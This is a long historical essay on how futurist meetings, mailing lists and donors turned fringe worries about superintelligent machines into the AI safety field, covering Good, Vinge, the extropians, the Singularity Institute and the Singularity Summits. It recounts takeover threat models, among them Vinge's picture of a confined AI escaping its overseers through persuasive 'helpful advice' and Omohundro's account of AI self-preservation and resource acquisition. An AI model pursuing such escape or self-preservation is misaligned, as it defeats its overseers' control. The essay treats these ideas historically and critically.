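# How futurist conferences turned fringe concerns about machine intelligence into a research field

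## What turns a fringe concern into a research field?

AI safety is research on how to keep advanced artificial intelligence (AI) from doing serious harm, including causing human extinction. Much of it concerns alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. In the early 1990s almost nobody was paid to study such questions. The people who discussed them were mostly futurists, and many were transhumanists, who believe that people should use technology to overcome human biological limits. They wrote to one another on mailing lists and met at small conferences, several in California. By 2026 the subject had university centres, teams inside the large AI companies, wealthy funders and a place in government policy.

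Meetings recur throughout that history. Futurists found donors at some of them, philosophers met AI researchers at others, and governments began holding their own summits in 2023. It is less clear how much the meetings contributed, because over the same decades AI went from often disappointing to being able to do a great deal of skilled work. Judging their contribution requires some knowledge of the argument behind the worry and of a few ideas from sociology about how new fields form.

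### Good's argument and his proposal

The British statistician I. J. Good broke German codes alongside Alan Turing at Bletchley Park in the Second World War, and the two talked there about intelligent machines. In 1965 Good published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, reprint its best-known passage, which breaks down into five steps:

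1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human being, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. Those machines could do the same again. Good called the runaway rise that follows an "intelligence explosion", and expected it to leave human intelligence far behind.
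5. The first ultraintelligent machine is then the last invention that people need ever make, on condition that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

The early steps of Good's argument follow almost from the definition. Most of the doubt is about what happens when the improvement is repeated. If I(n) is the ability of the nth machine and g(n) is the fraction by which its successor improves on it, then I(n+1) = (1 + g(n)) × I(n). If the gain stays at 50 per cent, ten generations multiply ability about 58 times. If the gain halves each time (50 per cent, then 25, then 12.5), ability never exceeds about 2.4 times its starting level, however long the process runs. Good's conclusion depends on a premise missing from the famous passage, that improvements do not get harder to find faster than the designers get better at finding them.

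Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, acknowledged that machine intelligence might have a ceiling but thought it "odds on" that it did not. The essay also sketches a route to an intelligence explosion, starting with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Engineers could probably match a baby at many times the expense, and the baby Newton for a small percentage more. They would then educate the machine, teach it its own construction and ask it for a larger and far more economical design. Good guessed the date would be 1978. He edited the anthology of "partly-baked ideas" in which the essay appeared, and an editor's note at the end gives psychical research as an example of a problem that might hold up even a very good machine.

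People who quote the 1965 passage often drop the condition about docility, as the filmmaker James Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*. They also tend to leave out the paper's opening sentence, in which Good, writing during the Cold War, said that human survival depended on building such a machine early. By 1998 he had changed his mind. In a biographical note that his former assistant gave to Barrat, Good suspected that "survival" should read "extinction", because international competition would make a takeover by machines impossible to prevent.

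In *Some future social repercussions of computers*, Good (1970) suggested an association to deal with the dangers of an ultraintelligent machine. Luke Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog (2012), reprints the passage in *AI Risk & Opportunity*. Good conceded that the chance of such a machine arriving soon might be small, but he thought the consequences so large that discussion could not wait. He hoped that people would have worked through the safeguards by 1980. He also warned against relying on switching off the power, because the machine could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, and choose older men who would not worry about losing their jobs. Later it could replace them with robots. He concluded that people had to watch the machine's "motivation", as they should with politicians.

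Nobody founded the association. The closest equivalents came two and three decades later. The first was the Extropy Institute, home of the extropians, the libertarian-leaning Californian branch of transhumanism. The second was the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit founded in 2000 and now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Until 2012, apparently no article cited the 1970 paper for its remarks on superintelligence (an intelligence that far exceeds the best human minds in practically every field).

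This silence seems odd at first, because Good was eminent. Barrat reports that Virginia Tech paid him more than its president. Good had also presented the argument to scientific audiences. *Good 1964*, on the blog flyingpenguin, reproduces his note that the 1965 paper grew out of talks at a Los Angeles conference on biocommunications in October 1962 and at the AI sessions of an engineers' meeting in January 1963. Yet an argument from a famous author, presented at two conferences and published in a journal, did not start a research field. The reason may be that nobody organised anything afterwards, or that the computers of 1970 could do too little to frighten anyone, and the episode fits either explanation.

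### Fringe, field and legitimation

A concern is on the fringe when people pursue it seriously but it has no place in the nearest established science. In *Our Final Century* (2003), Martin Rees, then Britain's Astronomer Royal, placed Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil, the best-known writers on the singularity, "at the very edge (or even beyond) the visionary fringe". The singularity is the point at which machine intelligence makes the future unpredictable to humans. Burden and colleagues quote Rees's remark in their chapter of an academic book that he co-edited twenty years later.

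A research field is a set of people and organisations who regard one another as working on the same subject. An outsider can check whether one exists by looking for several signs. Universities or companies advertise posts in it, journals and refereed conferences accept papers on it, funders have budgets for it, and doctoral students can write theses on it without ruining their career prospects. The most demanding sign is acceptance by the neighbouring science, here AI research, whose members debate the subject's claims in their own journals and no longer argue about whether serious people should discuss them. These signs can appear at different times, since a rich donor can pay for posts and grants within a year, but acceptance by AI researchers takes longer.

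Legitimation is the process by which a topic gains acceptance as a proper subject of research. *Legitimacy and Field Configuring Events*, a study of institutions in sport, uses the sociologist Mark Suchman's definition, in which legitimacy depends on how appropriate conduct seems within a "socially constructed system of norms, values, beliefs and definitions". Because legitimacy depends on perception, researchers can accept a topic that rests on a mistake or go decades without accepting a correct warning.

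### Movements inside science

In *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, the sociologists Frickel and Gross (2005) treat new schools of thought as a kind of social movement. They define such a movement as a collective effort to pursue a research programme against resistance from other scholars. Without that resistance, the work is ordinary research. The theory consists of four propositions, all about likelihood.

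A movement is more likely to emerge when people of high standing object to the dominant ideas of their discipline. Dissent can damage a person's reputation, and a famous professor can withstand that better than a student can.

A fringe concern is more likely to become a research field when it has access to resources. Money and places to publish come first, but the people working on it also need jobs and some prospect of prestige.

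An intellectual movement does better the more local settings it has where members can spend time with possible recruits. Understanding Society's *Mechanisms and intellectual movements* (2014) gives Frickel and Gross's examples: laboratories, conferences, research retreats and academic departments.

Lastly, its success depends on framing. Members have to connect their ideas to what people in the discipline already care about. An engineer who dismisses the idea of machines taking over the world may well listen to a talk on software that misinterprets its instructions.

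The founders of AI safety lacked the standing that Frickel and Gross expect. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who started the Singularity Institute at twenty, had no university education. Nick Bostrom, who later founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, was a student when he joined the extropians' mailing list in 1995. Robin Hanson, another early member of the list, had worked on AI for Lockheed and NASA but got his doctorate, in social science, only in 1997. None of them had a great reputation in AI research to risk or to lend. Good had such a reputation but never built an organisation. A single exception cannot refute a theory about likelihoods, but this one suggests that people without status have to borrow it, and that they need places where those who have it will come and meet them.

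The movement's leaders took an interest in this literature. Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, interviewed Frickel for its website in *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements* (2014). Frickel said it is largely a mistake to believe that the best new ideas drive science. In his account, a good idea is necessary but not sufficient, and ideas win when their champions build networks and alliances behind them. The two never discuss AI, though it is a fair guess that Muehlhauser's interest was partly practical.

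There are two reasons to use the theory with care. Understanding Society objects that Frickel and Gross mostly list conditions that help or hinder a movement, and seldom trace how a particular institution or funding source changed a movement's outcome. The theory also sets aside whether a movement's ideas are true. That is sensible for many purposes, but here it leaves out the important possibility that a concern spreads because events bear it out.

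### Boundary work

Established scientists help decide what counts as a field. In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, Gieryn (1983) called their efforts to mark some people or claims as outside science "boundary work". Philosophers had long looked for a rule that would separate science from everything else, but Gieryn examined the separation as a practical matter for scientists. It brings them authority and careers, denies both to "pseudoscientists", and protects research from political interference. Gieryn later examined disputes over phrenology, cold fusion, organic farming and other subjects in *Cultural Boundaries of Science*, and found no stable criterion that separates science from non-science in every case.

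Rees's remark about the visionary fringe was boundary work on a small scale, as was his comparison of the singularity to the Rapture, the moment when some Christians believe God will carry the faithful up to heaven. Such a boundary may still be in the right place. Burden and colleagues, who write as members of the field, find Rees's scepticism perfectly reasonable because the ideas then had neither a formal framework nor supporting observations. Members of a young field draw boundaries too. Burden and colleagues divide the field's history into a speculative period up to about 2000 and a more rigorous one after it, which distances present-day researchers from the less respectable futurists who came first.

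### What a meeting can do

A field-configuring event is a meeting that shapes a new field by fixing its membership, language and agenda. Lampel and Meyer list six characteristics of these events in *Field-Configuring Events as Structuring Mechanisms* (2008). The event brings people from different professions, organisations and places to one location for a few hours or days. It leaves room for unplanned face-to-face conversation and includes some ceremony or theatre. Participants exchange information, work out together what it means, and leave with contacts and reputation they can use elsewhere.

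Lampel and Meyer's summary of a study by Raghu Garud shows how much such an occasion can matter. In the 1980s the makers of cochlear implants, which stimulate the inner ear electrically so that deaf people can hear, disagreed over whether a device should have one electrode or several. Both sides had papers to support them. Garud attended professional meetings in 1985 and 1987 at which the two camps fought bitterly, and then a "consensus" conference at the National Institutes of Health, the American government's medical research agency, where he saw the dispute resolved. Devices with several electrodes have since become standard. The conference put the rivals in one room with a body that had authority over standards, with a statement due at the end, which a journal article reporting the same data could not have done.

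The early futurists could talk to each other on the extropians' mailing list, which carried hundreds of discussions from 1991 onwards, including several arguments that later became well known. But a mailing list mostly reaches people who already care enough to subscribe, and the early subscribers had agreed to keep their discussions private. A conference can draw in a curious investor for an afternoon. When a well-known professor shares a platform there with an unknown speaker, everybody present can see it, and the organisers can mention it in next year's invitations. This public association is probably the most valuable thing a meeting offers founders with little status of their own.

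Not every meeting has this power. Lampel and Meyer distinguish events with a strong mandate, whose decisions the field treats as authoritative, from events with a weak mandate, which influence a field only through the acquaintances people make there. The futurist conferences began with weak mandates at best. Organisers also often miss their aims. In 1998 Rob Stuart, a fellow at an American foundation, began a series of planning meetings to launch a national strategy for technology in nonprofits, but at the concluding conference the foundation officers backed a rival instead. *On Melting Summits*, a long-term study of United Nations climate conferences, examines why they failed to produce meaningful solutions.

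It is hard to credit meetings with the rise of a field, for two reasons. First, Lampel and Meyer describe conferences helping fields grow and growing fields producing conferences, so a large, successful meeting may be a symptom of growth already under way. Second, meetings leave programmes, participant lists and recordings, while a private conversation or a slow change of mind after seeing a new result usually leaves no record. Anyone who works from the surviving records will therefore find conferences at every turning point, whether or not the conferences caused it.

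### The main meetings, 1993 to 2026

- **1993, Ohio:** Vinge presents *The Coming Technological Singularity*, which quotes Good's argument, at a symposium with NASA sponsorship.
- **1994, Sunnyvale, California:** The Extropy Institute holds Extro 1, its first conference.
- **1998, Weesp, Netherlands:** European transhumanists hold the first TransVision conference.
- **2000, California:** At a gathering of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology group, Yudkowsky and two supporters discuss founding an organisation for AI safety.
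- **2006, Stanford University:** The first Singularity Summit takes place.
- **2008, Oxford:** The Future of Humanity Institute hosts a conference on global catastrophic risks.
- **2009, Asilomar, California:** A panel of the main American association of AI researchers discusses the long-term future of AI.
- **2011, Oxford:** The Future of Humanity Institute holds its Winter Intelligence conference on machine intelligence.
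- **2012, San Francisco:** The Singularity Institute runs its last Singularity Summit.
- **2015, San Juan, Puerto Rico:** The Future of Life Institute, a new nonprofit, brings AI researchers together with people worried about AI.
- **2017, Asilomar:** The same institute holds a second conference, which produces a list of principles for AI.
- **2023, Bletchley Park:** The British government hosts the first AI Safety Summit, where Good and Turing had once broken codes.
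- **2024, Seoul:** South Korea and Britain co-host the second summit of the series.
- **2025, Paris:** France hosts the third, under the name AI Action Summit.
- **2026, New Delhi:** India hosts the fourth, the AI Impact Summit.

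## Who first brought people together over the danger of machine intelligence?

The people who eventually took up Good's concern had mostly met through their interest in other technologies, above all nanotechnology, which aims to build things atom by atom. The American engineer Eric Drexler, whose plans other scientists later disputed, popularized the idea in *Engines of Creation* (1986). He and Christine Peterson founded the Foresight Institute the same year, according to its *About* page. Drexler also expected machines of superhuman intelligence. Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* summarizes Drexler's view that these machines would threaten the human status quo, but that people could confine them, physically or with rules, and use their results safely.

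Robin Hanson met this circle when he moved to California in 1984. It included programmers from Project Xanadu, an early attempt to link the world's documents. The group discussed AI alongside nanotechnology and cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them later. Drexler showed Hanson a draft of his book. Hanson and many of the Xanadu people later joined the extropians' mailing list.

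These details come from Luke Muehlhauser's 2012 history, written while he ran the Singularity Institute. He had access to the people involved, but he was writing about his own employer, and he apologised for giving Yudkowsky more space than the others because the two worked together. Surviving programmes and messages from the time do not support him on every point.

### Vinge's warning at a NASA symposium

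Vinge presented his paper in March 1993 at a two-day symposium in a Holiday Inn in Westlake, Ohio. A volunteer group at NASA's Lewis Research Center had organised it to encourage far-off ideas in aerospace. Schilling (1992) posted the call for papers, *Announcement and CFP : Vision-21 Symposium*, which invited visions of space propulsion, power and communication in the age of "cyberspace" and did not mention any danger from AI. The proceedings, NASA's *Vision-21* (1993), list 75 attendees, most of them NASA staff or contractors, but include only names from D to Z, so the real number was somewhat higher. Other contributors proposed a survey of the whole galaxy and a "utility fog" that could be used as a universal building material.

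Vinge told this group that technology would produce greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He thought it might come from AI, large computer networks, close links between people and computers, or biology. He complained that Good had described runaway growth in intelligence without pursuing its "most disturbing consequences", which he thought included the physical extinction of the human race.

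Much of the paper explains why the obvious precautions would fail. Vinge argued against physical confinement by asking readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. The prisoner could spend a year planning an escape while about half a minute passed for the masters, and would sooner or later offer them "helpful advice" that happened to open the door. Vinge thought that built-in rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less able than its unrestricted rivals, so competition would favour the dangerous versions. He expected competition to defeat a legal ban too, since a ban would only ensure that somebody else got the technology first.

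Vinge warned of the danger but proposed no research on controlling machine intelligence. He put his hopes in what he called intelligence amplification, which meant using computers to improve people instead of replacing them. His examples included chess tournaments for teams of humans and machines. But he admitted that this path was not clearly safer, because amplified humans would keep an evolved taste for deadly competition.

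The audience in Ohio did not discuss the danger at length. According to NASA's notes, the workshop with Vinge covered computers as tools for sculptors and public access to the internet. The closing panel came closer to the subject when the moderator asked what purpose machines would have once they were smarter than people. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, replied that they would compete against each other. He said people would be "out of the game", living in retirement on the taxes of fully automated companies. Carol Stoker, a NASA planetary scientist, asked whether anybody wanted to end up there. Myron Krueger, a pioneer of virtual reality, answered that people would always invent new tasks for themselves, and that there was a race to get there first anyway. At the end, the moderator asked the panelists to name one technology they wished for. Moravec chose time travel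 and Vinge chose cheap transport into orbit.

The symposium itself was probably not a turning point. According to his *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, Vinge had been publishing on the singularity since a January 1983 column in *Omni*, and most readers probably found the 1993 paper online or in *Whole Earth Review*, which ran a slightly different version that winter. But the symposium did attach NASA's name to the paper. Five years later, the Australian writer Damien Broderick opened an essay with Vinge's prediction and credited it to the "NASA VISION-21 Symposium", which sounds more authoritative than a science-fiction novelist's opinion.

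### The extropians and Hanson's written symposium

The most attentive readers of Vinge's idea were on the extropians' list. Hanson, Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the Swedish researcher Anders Sandberg argued about it there. The investor Peter Thiel and Julian Assange, who later founded WikiLeaks, also posted to the list. The mood was mostly hopeful. The Extropy Institute, which the philosopher Max More helped found, made "dynamic optimism" one of its principles. Moravec, who had told the NASA audience in 1993 that people would soon be retired, gave the keynote at the institute's first Extro conference in 1994.

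Hanson thought these conversations wandered too much to test the idea. In 1998 he organised a written symposium, which he describes in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. He invited comments on Vinge's writings, and his notice, *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion* (Hanson, 1998), set a limit of 1,500 words per comment. Vinge then replied, and two weeks of open debate followed on the extropians' list. Hanson counts 34 invitations and thirteen comments, including himself in both figures. Good, Moravec and Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, had the greatest standing on machine intelligence among the invitees, but none of them commented. Those who did were mostly regulars of the list, with a few science-fiction writers.

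The comments were more critical than one might expect from a meeting of enthusiasts, though most of the criticism concerned how fast and strange the singularity would be, not how dangerous. Hanson attacked the unstated premise in Good's famous passage. He wrote that computers had been making engineers much "smarter" for decades, yet chip progress had not accelerated, because design tasks had become harder at the same time. Schooling shows the same pattern, since teachers start with the most valuable ideas and later lessons add less. Max More expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He accepted that human-level AI would come, but argued that a superintelligence would still need money, experiments and the cooperation of slower people and companies.

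In his replies, Vinge still expected the change to be very fast, but he hoped for a slow one because it would be much safer. The worst case he could think of was a sudden take-off during an arms race between two states, each convinced that the first to build a superintelligence would win. He wrote that this "might be a real extinction event". He also noticed that most people in earlier conversations had doubted that machines could ever equal humans, whereas Hanson's contributors accepted that premise and mainly objected to his claim that people could not understand what came afterwards.

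Two of the youngest contributors disagreed about where a superintelligent machine would get its goals, a question that later became central to AI safety. Bostrom thought its makers would supply them, by design or by mistake. He thought a superintelligence could have the sole purpose of turning the universe into as many park benches as possible, though he found it hard to imagine why anybody would build one. On this view, a machine could be intelligent without having good values, and a serious design error could be fatal.

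Yudkowsky, then about nineteen, took the opposite view. He wrote that he could not work out the ultimate good himself, but that a superintelligence would be better at discovering it, more likely to be motivated by it and better able to bring it about. Creating one was therefore the best available goal for anybody who wanted to do good. His first allegiance was to the Singularity, and he would side with the machines over humanity if he had to choose. He also thought it dangerous to impose goals on an AI, because the meaning of phrases such as "serve humans" might shift inside it. His argument depends on moral questions having true answers that any sufficiently intelligent mind will find and obey. Yudkowsky recognized this and conceded that he could be "suicidally wrong" if morality was instead a product of human evolution.

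Vinge admitted that he felt a strong emotional sympathy with this essay, and he distrusted it for that reason. He observed that many of the most persuasive ideologies have drawn their force from claims that an event is both good and inevitable, whether or not the claims were true.

Also in 1998, Bostrom and the British philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association. They wanted a more mature and academically respectable transhumanism than was usual on the extropians' list, though they were themselves outside respectable science. Bostrom wrote one of the association's early documents, a long set of questions and answers, with suggestions from more than fifty people. He was also building an academic career, though he had learned about AI and the other transhumanist subjects on the list. He took his doctorate at the London School of Economics in 2000, moved to Yale as a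 postdoctoral fellow and started his Oxford institute in 2005.

### The Foresight gathering of May 2000

Yudkowsky learned of the singularity as a boy, when he read a passage in Vinge's *True Names and Other Dangers* about the point where prediction breaks down. He decided on the spot how he would spend his life. He found readers and opponents on the mailing list. According to Muehlhauser, Max More's comment in Hanson's symposium prompted Yudkowsky to begin *Coding a Transhuman AI*, because he thought More underestimated how different from humans an AI would be.

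By then Yudkowsky was also looking for money and colleagues. He announced a new mailing list for "Singularitarians" that he said would pool their time, brains, influence and money (Yudkowsky, 1999). On 1 January 2000 he published *The Plan to Singularity*, which proposed reaching the Singularity by developing AI as open-source software, with a target date of 2010 if work began soon (Yudkowsky, 2000). He hoped this approach would set off a whole AI industry. The plan also proposed creating an institution for the purpose, more than four months before the meeting where the institute's founders are supposed to have discussed the idea.

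That meeting was the Foresight Institute's spring gathering for its Senior Associates, a class of donors. Foresight had held a similar weekend a year earlier and promised 200 of "the most forward-looking minds on the planet" in the notice for its *1999 Foresight Gathering*. The 2000 meeting ran from 19 to 21 May in Palo Alto under the title "Engines of Creation 2000: Confronting Singularity". Registration cost $395 to $595, according to Foresight's *Spring 2000 Senior Associates Gathering* page. Writing from Alaska, Grigg (2000) passed the announcement on to the extropians in *a coming gathering of Senior Associates at the Foresight Institute* and complained that he was too poor to go.

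The announcement listed Drexler, Minsky and the publisher Tim O'Reilly among the expected attendees. Captions on the Foresight Institute's *Spring 2000 Foresight/IMM Senior Associates Gathering* page identify Drexler at the event, along with the investor Steve Jurvetson, the open-source advocate Eric Raymond and Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems. That spring, Joy had published an essay in *Wired* arguing that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology might make humans an endangered species, and that people should give up developing them.

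Nanotechnology still seems to have provoked the strongest feelings. Participants could bet on the future in a small prediction market, and the Foresight Institute's *Idea Futures Activity at the 2000 Senior Associates Gathering* (2000) reports two new claims about how and when AI would appear. But the most contentious bets were on when someone would win a nanotechnology prize.

Yudkowsky told readers of the Foresight Institute (2000) news page that a new version of *Coding a Transhuman AI* was ready for review. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* quotes a description of it as "rushed out in time for the Foresight Gathering". The document explained how to build a "seed AI", a program able to understand and rewrite its own source code. At the gathering, Muehlhauser writes, Yudkowsky discussed founding an organisation with Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel. The three founded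 the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence on 27 July, less than ten weeks later.

Only Muehlhauser's account places the decisive conversation at the gathering, but a message from one of the founders fits it well. Five days after the weekend ended, Atkins (2000) told the extropians that it had been great for networking, funding and meeting people one knew by reputation, but disappointing as a source of ideas. He wrote that most participants knew less about the singularity than he and others on the list did, and that he was surprised at how conservative many of them were.

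Atkins's verdict suggests that the ideas, and probably the acquaintance, came from the list, while the gathering brought together for a weekend people who already favoured the plan. The Foresight Institute encouraged this use of its meetings. Its *2000 Fall Foresight Gathering* programme, for the next meeting in September, kept at least half the weekend free for informal discussion and offered a room for demonstrations and "dealmaking". The three people involved agreed with one another and had a written plan, so they might well have founded their institute by email. The gathering probably led them to found it sooner, but there is little sign that it did more.

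### An institute for building AI

The institute's founders set out to build a superintelligence, so Muehlhauser's description of the May conversation as being about "an organization specializing in AI safety" fits what the institute had become by 2012 better than what it was in 2000. When the Singularity Institute gained tax-exempt status in April 2001, the Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status* carried Yudkowsky's announcement that the new organization's long-term purpose was to "directly implement" the Singularity. That July, in a message to the extropians, Yudkowsky (2001) launched a project to create a programming language called Flare. As late as April 2004, Nova (2004), in *[Prospective] The Singularity Institute* quoted the institute's description of itself as "devoted solely to creating the Singularity".

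The change began within about eight months of the founding, when Yudkowsky started to doubt that high intelligence would bring benevolence with it, the main assumption behind his 1998 argument. If a superintelligence does not discover the good by itself, its behaviour depends on the goals its designers give it, and the first team to succeed may settle the future for everybody. Designers could not rely on trial and error, because the first mistake might leave no chance to correct it. In 2001 he published *Creating Friendly AI*, on how to design an AI that stays good for humans, and the institute announced that it was beginning to "evangelize" the idea to other AI projects.

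For some years the Singularity Institute warned about the danger of machine intelligence while planning to build it. In its May 2004 newsletter, *The SIAI Voice* (2004), the institute asked for donations toward a subsistence salary for Yudkowsky, explaining that his theory of Friendly AI had to be sufficiently complete before its AI project could "responsibly begin". It still aimed to build AI, but only after meeting a condition that nobody knew how to meet. The institute had become a safety organisation largely by postponing its original purpose, and it had not yet persuaded anyone else to delay building AI.

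Tyler Emerson, who became the institute's executive director in March 2004, recruited Bostrom and Christine Peterson of Foresight as advisers. Almost everyone the institute could call on still came from the groups that had been talking to each other since the early 1990s.

### Why AI researchers left the subject to futurists

The simplest reason is that most people did not believe the premise. *The Coming Technological Singularity* concedes that AI enthusiasts had been making similar predictions for thirty years, and a researcher who had seen several predicted dates pass had little reason to plan for the next one. Doubters could also point to the technology of the early 1990s, when programs could play chess well but had trouble recognising objects. Nobody could test a theory about controlling a superintelligence on such machines.

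Disbelief is only part of the explanation, because some researchers did expect thinking machines. In August 1992 the computer maker Thinking Machines Corporation held a workshop called "How We Will Build a Machine that Thinks". Vinge reports that most participants accepted Moravec's estimate that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years. They focused on how to build the machine, and computer scientists could win grants and advance their careers by doing that work. Krueger complained at the NASA symposium that researchers had to produce about four journal articles a year, which left little time for long-term ideas, let alone the end of the human era.

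The few warnings from inside the field appeared in odd places. In 1984 Minsky, one of the most famous AI researchers of the time, wrote that people who give powerful machines goals risk having those goals misinterpreted, and that the slightest carelessness in design could lead a self-improving program to put its own goals ahead of ours. His warning is close to the modern problem of alignment, but he published it in an afterword to Vinge's story *True Names*, where his colleagues were unlikely to look for a research problem.

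From the early 1990s, philosophers and some AI researchers published related academic work on "artificial morality" and later "machine ethics", mostly asking how to make limited machines behave ethically. The futurists had little contact with them and were partly to blame for this. Muehlhauser, a colleague of Yudkowsky's who admired his *Creating Friendly AI*, called it disorganised, said that it used invented terms where standard ones existed, and listed more than thirty earlier works that it could have cited. As late as January 2006, Yudkowsky wrote that, as far as he could tell, there were "no existing major works to cite".

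## What did the Singularity Summits achieve?

In February 2006 Peter Thiel, a co-founder of the payments company PayPal, gave the Singularity Institute $100,000. Three months later the institute held the first Singularity Summit, which it had founded with Thiel and Ray Kurzweil, and it held one every year until 2012. Unlike the Foresight gatherings, which had been weekends for donors, the Summits were open to the public. Emerson (2007) wrote in *The Singularity Summit 2007, September 8th-9th, San Francisco, CA* that only a small group of scientists knew about the central issues of advanced AI, and that he had created the event to widen the discussion.

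### From a free day at Stanford to a $498 weekend

The first Summit took place on a Saturday in Stanford University's Memorial Auditorium, and admission was free. The press release, shared in Yudkowsky (2006), *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*, names a Stanford academic programme as host. The sponsors included Thiel's hedge fund, Kurzweil's website and a student transhumanist club. Fight Aging!'s *Roundup on the Singularity Summit at Stanford* quotes a blogger who had worked with the organisers and reported more than 1,800 filled seats and a waiting list of another 1,000 people. The environmental writer Bill McKibben, who objected to the idea of living forever, was due to appear from Maine as a life-size 3D image.

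The 2007 Summit ran for two days at San Francisco's Palace of Fine Arts, and tickets cost $50. Bailey (2007), in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, put the audience at about 600, so ticket sales would have raised at most $30,000. *SIAI* (2011), an outsider's reading of the institute's tax filings, lists the event's cost as $101,577.

The Summit moved to San Jose in 2008 and then alternated between New York and San Francisco. Myers (2009), in *Machine Intelligence*, reported that more than 800 people attended the 2009 Summit at the 92nd Street Y in New York and that tickets cost $498. If everybody had paid that much, the institute would have taken in nearly $400,000, but the Summit first made a surplus only in 2010, so either costs must have risen steeply or many people must have paid less. In an early 2011 interview with the charity evaluator GiveWell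 (2011), the institute described the Summit as "(slightly) revenue-positive", so the event was covering its costs by then but had not funded much research.

### Promise and peril on the programme

At the first Summit, Nick Bostrom spoke about existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's potential. At the 2007 Summit, which advertised the "promise and peril" of advanced AI, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that a self-improving AI would behave like an extremely rational economic agent. It would use its resources efficiently, protect itself, acquire more resources and look for new ways to reach its goals. Such a machine could become a dangerous competitor to people even if nobody designed it to be hostile. J. Storrs Hall, who wrote about machine ethics, argued against giving AI fixed moral rules, and asked the audience to imagine applying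 the Code of Hammurabi to the Enron scandal. He wanted machines to have something like a conscience, which could extend old rules to new cases.

MIRI's *Singularity Summit* page lists 19 individual talks for 2007. Judging by their titles and Bailey's report, at least five dealt with the dangers of AI or ways to control it.

Three years later, in 2010, only one of the 21 talks and panels listed on the same page was plainly about safety, judging by the titles. It was David Hanson's "Why Characters Are Key to Friendly A.I." Even Yudkowsky spoke on "Simplified humanism and positive futurism". Nine of the talks and panels concerned benefits such as longer lives, better brains and new energy, eight concerned how minds work or how to build one, and three fit none of these groups.

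Titles are only a rough guide to what speakers said. Omohundro's 2007 talk raised risks under the neutral title "The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence", and some of the 2010 speakers may well have raised them too. Still, anyone who read the 2010 programme without knowing the organisers would probably have taken it for a conference on medicine and brain science.

### Thiel's money and the institute's access to elites

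Thiel's first gift came before the first Summit, so the Summits cannot have persuaded him to start giving. In May 2007 he backed the Singularity Institute's $400,000 matching campaign for research on safe self-improving systems, according to Boing Boing's *Singularity Institute raising money for "stable self-improving systems"* (2007). The tax filings record $125,000 from him that year, and gifts from two other donors brought the total from large gifts to $323,000. That was a lot for such a small organisation. The figures it gave GiveWell in 2011 for full-time salaries and visiting fellows add up to only about $400,000 a year.

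Thiel also tried to persuade other rich people to donate. In December 2010 he invited guests to an evening of "Breakthrough Philanthropy" for eight groups, including the Singularity Institute, the Foresight Institute and Humanity Plus, the renamed World Transhumanist Association. Xconomy's *Peter Thiel Challenges Silicon Valley's Wealthy to Back "Breakthrough" Philanthropic Causes* estimated that 200 people came. Thiel promised to match each guest's donations to each group, up to $1,000.

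In 2012 the institute's director wrote that the Summits had given it much of its access to cultural, academic and business elites. The speaker lists partly support this claim. Over seven years they included the philosopher David Chalmers, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Steven Pinker, Google's research director Peter Norvig and Intel's chief technology officer Justin Rattner. But five of the eleven speakers at the first Summit in 2006 (Bostrom, Drexler, More, Peterson and Yudkowsky) were old acquaintances from the extropian and Foresight circles.

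Eminent speakers did not necessarily share the institute's concern either. Sebastian Thrun, the director of Stanford's AI laboratory, spent most of his 2006 talk on a robot car and said little about the Singularity, according to *Is the singularity near?* (2006), a report by a blogger who admired the talk. In his 2007 talk, Norvig questioned whether progress was accelerating at all and pointed out that world economic output had grown at a fairly steady rate for a century.

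Sceptical speakers were still useful to the institute. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter was sceptical of the Singularity, but said at the first Summit that it would be "hugely irresponsible" for scientists not to try to work out what was coming. The institute quoted him in the next year's press release, which also mentioned his Pulitzer Prize. Support from a famous doubter for taking the subject seriously helps a fringe group more than support from another believer.

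Other people found the institute without the Summits. GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010) says its author knew the subject only from two blogs, Overcoming Bias and Less Wrong, and from talking to the institute's president, Michael Vassar. Yudkowsky wrote for these blogs almost daily between 2006 and 2009. They attracted readers who enjoyed long arguments about how to do the most good, some of whom later became very important to the field's finances. The director's claim therefore seems fair for famous speakers and journalists, but it seems to give the Summits too much credit for attracting committed supporters.

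### How DeepMind found its first investor

The strongest evidence for the director's claim is the company that Demis Hassabis, a British neuroscientist and former chess prodigy, started with Shane Legg, an AI researcher from New Zealand, and Mustafa Suleyman, a friend from Hassabis's schooldays. In 2010 Hassabis wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to do any intellectual task that a human can, but few investors were interested in AI at all, let alone in a plan this ambitious. That August, he and Legg both spoke at the Summit in San Francisco.

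Hodson writes in *DeepMind and Google* that Hassabis had spent a year trying to get an invitation, and that the lecture was an "alibi" for getting a minute with Thiel. Hassabis declined to be interviewed, so Hodson relied on 25 sources, most of them anonymous. Hassabis later told the story himself to Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023), in *Ego, fear and money*. He said he had prepared for a year to meet Thiel, and had planned to talk about chess because he knew Thiel loved the game. They met at a cocktail party in Thiel's San Francisco house, where Hassabis was pleased to see a chessboard. Yudkowsky had introduced them.

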